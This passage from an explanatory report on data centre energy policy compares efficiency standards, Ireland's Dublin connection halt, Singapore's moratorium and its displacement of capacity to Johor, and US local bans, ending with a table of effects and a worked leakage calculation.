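Some European governments also set efficiency standards. Germany's 2023 law set a maximum PUE of 1.2 for new data centres that open from July 2026, with time to reach it. The common criticism is that such rules limit the overhead on each unit of computing and leave the number of units free to grow. Suppose a country's data centres have 500 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.5, so that they draw 750 MW. Cutting the PUE to 1.2 brings the draw down to 600 MW:

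500 MW × 1.2 = 600 MW

625 MW × 1.2 = 750 MW

The saving is gone once computing has grown by a quarter. That takes less than a year and a half at 17% a year, the rate at which the world's data centre electricity use grew in 2025. Efficiency rules cannot keep a region within a fixed supply, but they are still worth having, because without them the same growth would have taken the draw to about 940 MW.

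### The halt around Dublin

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to judge each data centre application by its location, ability to generate its own power and willingness to reduce demand. The transmission operator, EirGrid, then said it did not expect to connect new data centres in the Dublin area until 2028. Developers treated the policy as a ban, although the government never passed one.

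Data centres' electricity use kept rising despite the halt. According to the Central Statistics Office, their share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Companies that had signed connection agreements before the halt kept adding servers at their sites. Growth in electricity use slowed from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The halt probably explains some of this slowdown, since permitted capacity may have been running out, but part of it could reflect the slower growth of an industry that is already large.

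Some developers applied for gas connections to generate their own power, which reduced demand on the electricity grid but added to Ireland's emissions. How much investment went abroad is unclear, because the same companies were expanding across Europe anyway.

In December 2025 the regulator replaced the halt with rules that let new data centres connect if they bring enough supply. Each must provide generation or storage, on its site or nearby, that matches its demand and is available to the market. It must also cover 80% of its yearly electricity use with new renewable power from Ireland, and has several years to reach that share. PJM tried and failed to introduce a similar condition for connecting.

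### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they used about 7% of its electricity. Land and clean power were also scarce. It lifted the ban in 2022 but kept control of total capacity. In 2023 the government awarded only 80 MW to four operators, chosen partly for efficiency, in a market that already had more than 1,000 MW. Its 2024 plan offered at least 300 MW more. Operators compete for a fixed amount of capacity, so more efficient sites let the country do more computing within the limit.

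The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021. By 2024 the research firm DC Byte counted more than 1,300 MW, including sites that developers were building or planning. Displacement from Singapore is the most plausible reason for the location, because many of the customers and network cables are in Singapore, and Johor's other advantages, cheap land and power, exist in much of the region. Nobody has measured how much of the growth displacement caused, and AI investment would have brought some data centres to Malaysia in any case.

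Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from gas, while the grid that serves Johor relies heavily on coal. A server that moved across the strait therefore probably caused more emissions than it would have in Singapore. In 2024, Johor's authorities also began to turn down some applications as concerns about power and water grew there.

### Moratoria in the United States

American towns and counties have mostly acted one at a time. Loudoun County, Virginia, ended automatic zoning approval for data centres in March 2025, and the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban that August after residents opposed a large project near the city's wells. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order banning construction of large data centres in the state for a year.

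It is too early to measure the effect of New York's one-year ban. The ban is short compared with the five years or more that BloombergNEF estimates developers need to plan and build a data centre, and it may delay projects by much less than a year if developers can keep planning during it.

AEP Ohio is the best American example of what happens when a halt on connections ends. The utility kept receiving requests during the halt and had about 30 GW of them when its tariff took effect. Much of that was speculative, but customers with firm plans had waited. The parent company's contracts in Ohio then grew quickly.

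In July, Trump argued against local resistance to data centres, telling governors and executives that if a community turned down the money, "somebody else is going to take it". He was probably right that rejected projects tend to go elsewhere, but a community short of water or grid capacity may still be better off without them.

### Which rules changed demand

| Rule | Total demand | Who pays | Location of the load |
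|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 pledge | No visible effect | Promises, with no enforcement | No visible effect |
| AEP Ohio tariff | Fewer speculative requests, but more contracts | Developers bear more of the cost of unused lines | Unknown |
| PJM's planned purchase | None yet | Zones where large loads grow | None yet |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Requests kept growing | Developers pay for studies and bear the first cuts | No sign that developers left |
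| Dublin halt | Use kept rising, but more slowly each year | Little change | Some probably moved |
| Singapore's moratorium and quotas | New capacity held to small amounts | Little change | Much probably moved to Johor |
| EU reporting | No direct effect | No change | No visible effect |

Only the Irish and Singaporean limits held back data centres that companies would otherwise have built, and they did so within their own territory. Whether such a limit helps depends partly on the share of the blocked load that reappears elsewhere, which economists call leakage:

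leakage = extra load elsewhere ÷ load that the limit prevented

If a city blocks 100 MW of data centres and developers build 80 MW of it in a neighbouring country, leakage is 80%. If each kilowatt-hour there causes 1.5 times the emissions, total emissions are 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what they would have been without the limit. At that ratio, the limit increases emissions when leakage is above 67%.

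Limits can still protect local resources when the data centres they block open elsewhere. A limit in Dublin protects the city's power lines even if every blocked data centre opens in another country, and a town that refuses a cooling tower keeps its water. Limits give the least protection to resources that cross their borders. If New York's ban sends a data centre to neighbouring Pennsylvania, the site adds to the peak load in PJM, and households in all 13 states of that market may pay for it.
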